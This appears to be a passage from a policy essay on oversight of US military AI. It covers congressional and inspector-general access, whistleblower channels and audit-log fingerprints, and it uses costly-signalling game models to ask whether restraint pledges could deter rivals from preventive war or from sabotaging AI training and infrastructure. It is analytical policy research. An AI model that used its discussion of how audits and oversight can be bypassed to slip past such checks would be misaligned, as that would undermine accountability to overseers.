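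The administration says the order protects the president's confidential deliberations from lawmakers who harass private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed a privilege to keep such deliberations confidential, and courts do not treat it as absolute. But the order covers companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. If a committee asked a supplier about misuse of its model, the supplier would have to notify the White House before answering. It could lose its contracts if it disobeyed, though the penalty is not automatic, according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026).

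Official auditors face limits too. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans on national security grounds, although Congress must be told within 30 days. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An AI system that sorts intercepted calls could fall under both exceptions. Forethought wants Congress to increase GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security work, which would help GAO build expertise but would leave both exceptions in place.

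The remaining safeguard is insiders who report misuse. Lawfare notes that the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because employees or soldiers spoke up, and it expects officials to give their most controversial work to AI systems that won't disclose it. Intelligence staff can legally bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

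In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting intelligence chief did not forward it, and the Office of Legal Counsel advised that he didn't have to, because the complaint concerned the president and not an intelligence activity. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson wrote to the committees himself. The White House released it about two weeks later, under heavy pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, saying he no longer had full confidence in him.

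The procedure therefore worked only after an official went beyond what it required, and he later lost his job. A whistleblower can also lose their security clearance, which can end their career, and courts generally won't second-guess the decision to revoke it. In a special access programme, the whistleblower may first have to find an inspector who is cleared to hear the complaint.

Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security speak to Congress more freely. Lawfare's agenda asks whether AI could give them an anonymous, untraceable channel, or whether government AI systems could report abuses to designated committees themselves. Automatic reports would not depend on anyone's courage, but they could overwhelm the committees. If software flagged one in a thousand of a ministry's 100,000 monthly requests, staff would get 100 alerts a month, most of them probably about innocent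 requests. Presidents also claim control over classified information and would resist a law that sent it to Congress without their approval.

A smaller step might avoid much of that fight. The ministry's system could send the hourly fingerprint of its audit log to a congressional committee as well as to the inspector. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the searches, but it would help the committee detect tampering with the log, even if the order to tamper was secret.

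## Would such procedures reassure foreign governments?

A foreign government may have more reason than Congress to fear what the United States will do with military AI, but unlike Congress, it cannot subpoena a supplier or send auditors into the Pentagon. If it is frightened enough, it might attack before the AI is ready.

### The fear of a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest consider what could happen if the United States built AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), well before anyone else. Such AI might design new weapons or cripple an enemy's computers. Some strategists think it could give the country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way through every form of power, indefinitely. A rival that expected this could no longer count on its nuclear weapons for protection, and might prefer to go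 to war before the United States gained that advantage rather than be defeated afterward.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. Mazarr, summarising their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes the rivals' options as ranging from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically damaging AI infrastructure.

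A rival might react this way even if a private company had built the AI without the government's help. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest propose restraint, meaning a promise not to threaten other countries' survival. This promise may not reassure foreign governments, because a government planning to break it would make it too.

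### Promises that cost something

A costly signal makes a promise or threat more believable because the government loses something by sending it, or would lose something by going back on its word. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two types, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes four, based on when the government takes the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

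| Signal | When the government pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Money already spent on making models respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later | None | A binding commitment to fund that research for ten years |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would cause a scandal if broken |
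| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that a third party holds |

An internal usage process mainly serves as a "tying hands" signal, because it hinders officials only if they try to break the government's promise about how it will use AI. Research on making models follow their specifications would add sunk costs, which the government pays upfront, and installment costs, which it pays over time. But a government wants obedient models anyway, so foreign governments could infer little about its intentions from its spending on this research.

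Patell and Guest call the tying-hands cost of this friction "minor, but nonzero". It is nonzero because someone would have to obtain a model without guardrails, get past the approvers and risk a leak, but minor because a government determined to attack could replace the approvers or repeal the rule.

Concern for its reputation might give the United States little additional reason to keep its promises. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since even a dominant country might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant.

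### When breaking a promise doesn't pay

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The government makes its promise, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive government would gain 100 by using the advantage. Its promise not to use it is believable only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. If evading the approvers and enduring the bad press amount to a loss of 2, the government still gains 98 by breaking it.

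A penalty of 100 would reassure the rival because even an aggressive government would have no reason to break its promise. The rival still wouldn't learn which type of government it faced, because both types would make the promise.

Sunk costs cannot achieve this, however large they are. In the same example, a restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 100. Raising the sunk cost therefore deters the restrained government first. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

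A reducible cost can work if the deposit is as large as the gain from attacking. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after an American attack. A country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while also attacking its rival. The United States would lose no comparable deposit if it broke an approval rule inside the Pentagon.

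Weak signals also become less convincing over time. One cause is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a government gains more from breaking its promise once it has the power. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. A record of good behaviour may not help much either, because the government built that record while other countries could still restrain it.

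The type shift problem is that leaders, or their aims, can change. A rival might trust the president who signs the rule but not the next one, or might expect any president to become more aggressive as dominance gets closer. In the model, a rival that fully trusts today's government still attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 400 from being trampled, it attacks when that chance is above 5%.

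The fate of President Obama's strike rules and of NSM-25 gives rival governments reason to worry that later presidents might not keep such procedures. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which a president could not undo alone. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

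### A rival close to its limit

Real rivals are uncertain about both American power and American intentions, which makes modest measures more useful. In another invented example, a rival will attack if it puts its risk of destruction above 5%. It sees a 20% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and, if that happens, a 30% chance that the United States will use the advantage to destroy it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so the rival attacks. If some measure lowers the 30% to 20%, the risk falls to 4% and the rival does not attack.

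| Chance that the US gains the advantage | Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2% | No attack either way |
| 20% | 6% | 4% | The measure prevents an attack |
| 50% | 15% | 10% | Attack either way |
| 100% | 30% | 20% | Attack either way |

The measure changes the outcome only if the rival puts the chance of an American advantage between about 17% and 25%. That range assumes a cut from 30% to 20%, which is a lot to expect from minor friction. If internal procedures lowered the figure only to 29%, the range would shrink to between 16.7% and 17.2%.

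Such measures can still help, because Washington doesn't know how much risk its rival would tolerate before attacking. Suppose that limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Lowering the perceived risk from 6% to 4% would then cut the chance of an attack from 30% to 20%. Even the smaller measure, which lowers the risk from 6% to 5.8%, would cut the chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the war would be between nuclear powers, that reduction justifies considerable administrative work. Patell and Guest also want to combine several weak measures, and point out that these may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance only until then.

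### How people respond to signals

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that internal procedures would reassure foreign governments. Quek tested all four types of signal and found that high-cost tying of hands made a threat more credible than a signal that cost nothing, but low-cost tying of hands did not. This is discouraging because internal procedures mostly tie hands at low cost. Reducible costs were the only type of signal that worked even when the costs were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected their judgements of a country's resolve.

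Both studies dealt with threats, whereas a country promising restraint has to give a believable assurance. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei suggesting that concern for reputation can also make assurances credible. But all of these experiments differ greatly from the situation of a government deciding whether to trust a country that might soon be able to destroy it.

Governments may also be reluctant to send strong signals. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) uses Cold War crises to argue that leaders avoid tying their hands because they fear a binding commitment will drag them into the wrong war. That fear is weaker here, since a promise of restraint is meant to keep a country out of a war. Still, the waivers in American rules on military AI fit Reiter's account of leaders who prefer not to bind themselves, and a foreign analyst who reads such a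 rule will probably look for the waiver first.

### Checking a rule from outside

A rival government would have to be confident that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help the United States trample it, and that the United States has no secret ones. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify. The United States could retrain a model after an inspection, and ruling out a secret model might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

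A rival government would also have to find out whether officials follow an internal procedure. Even GAO relied largely on Pentagon officials' own answers. The Pentagon could send a rival the hourly fingerprint of its audit log, but that would be useful only if the rival could later read the log.

In a chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspections are difficult because military and civilian AI look almost the same. Inspectors would have to examine systems closely, which could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Inspectors might then be able to identify military systems, but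 they still wouldn't know who had approved an operation.

Publishing a procedure can alarm foreign governments. A detailed rule on who may use AI against nuclear command networks suggests that the United States has such AI or expects to have it soon. Patell and Guest see this risk in changing the rules for Special Access Programs or the directive on autonomous weapons, although they think the benefits of new rules for those programmes would probably outweigh it. General rules written years before the capability exists would reveal less.

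Other American policies affect how a rival reads the rule. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions and to trust actions more than words. The Pentagon has announced an "AI-first" force, and the annex to NSPM-11 is classified. Both could draw Beijing's attention away from a new approval rule.

### Is there an advantage to fear?

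Fearon, whose 1997 article set out the idea of tying hands, doubts that AI will give any country the power it would be promising not to use. In the essay collection, he argues that to gain that power, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, in an operation it could not rehearse, or build a nearly perfect defence. The rival could respond with decoys or by smuggling bombs into American cities. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. If rivals agree with Fearon, the first figure in the example is close to zero and they need little reassurance.

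*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country still using today's systems, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, without a single moment when one side could impose its will. He reported in February 2026 that Chinese experts, by most accounts, did not think a moment of profound disadvantage was approaching. AI has advanced quickly since then, so their views may have changed.

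The opposing view has influential supporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that the leader's advantage could become permanent and that cyberattacks might leave a rival completely unable to retaliate. It quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough.

The risk of war depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate AI's military potential to a nervous rival. In the example above, persuading the rival that the chance of an American advantage was 15% instead of 20% would lower its risk to 4.5%, enough to prevent the attack without any new procedure. But grand predictions attract investors, so AI companies have strong reasons to keep making them.

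### Does restraint concede too much?

Someone who believes that AI could let the United States permanently win its contest with China may see a promise of restraint as giving up that victory. Patell and Guest reply that the promise is meant to spare the United States a ruinous war. It would give up only the option of threatening its rivals' survival, and could still defend itself and outcompete them. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. But they acknowledge that a country able to make binding promises may face pressure to make more of them, including unreasonable ones.

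Other strategists would rely less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance, and suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Resilience and reassurance can also conflict, since hardening data centres against attack removes a vulnerability that might have reassured a rival.

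Internal procedures are easier to defend against the charge of conceding too much than a deposit of chips would be. They give foreign governments no control over American weapons, and they protect Americans from misuse at home even if China ignores them. But the United States has good reasons to adopt such procedures anyway, so a rival can learn little from them about American intentions abroad.
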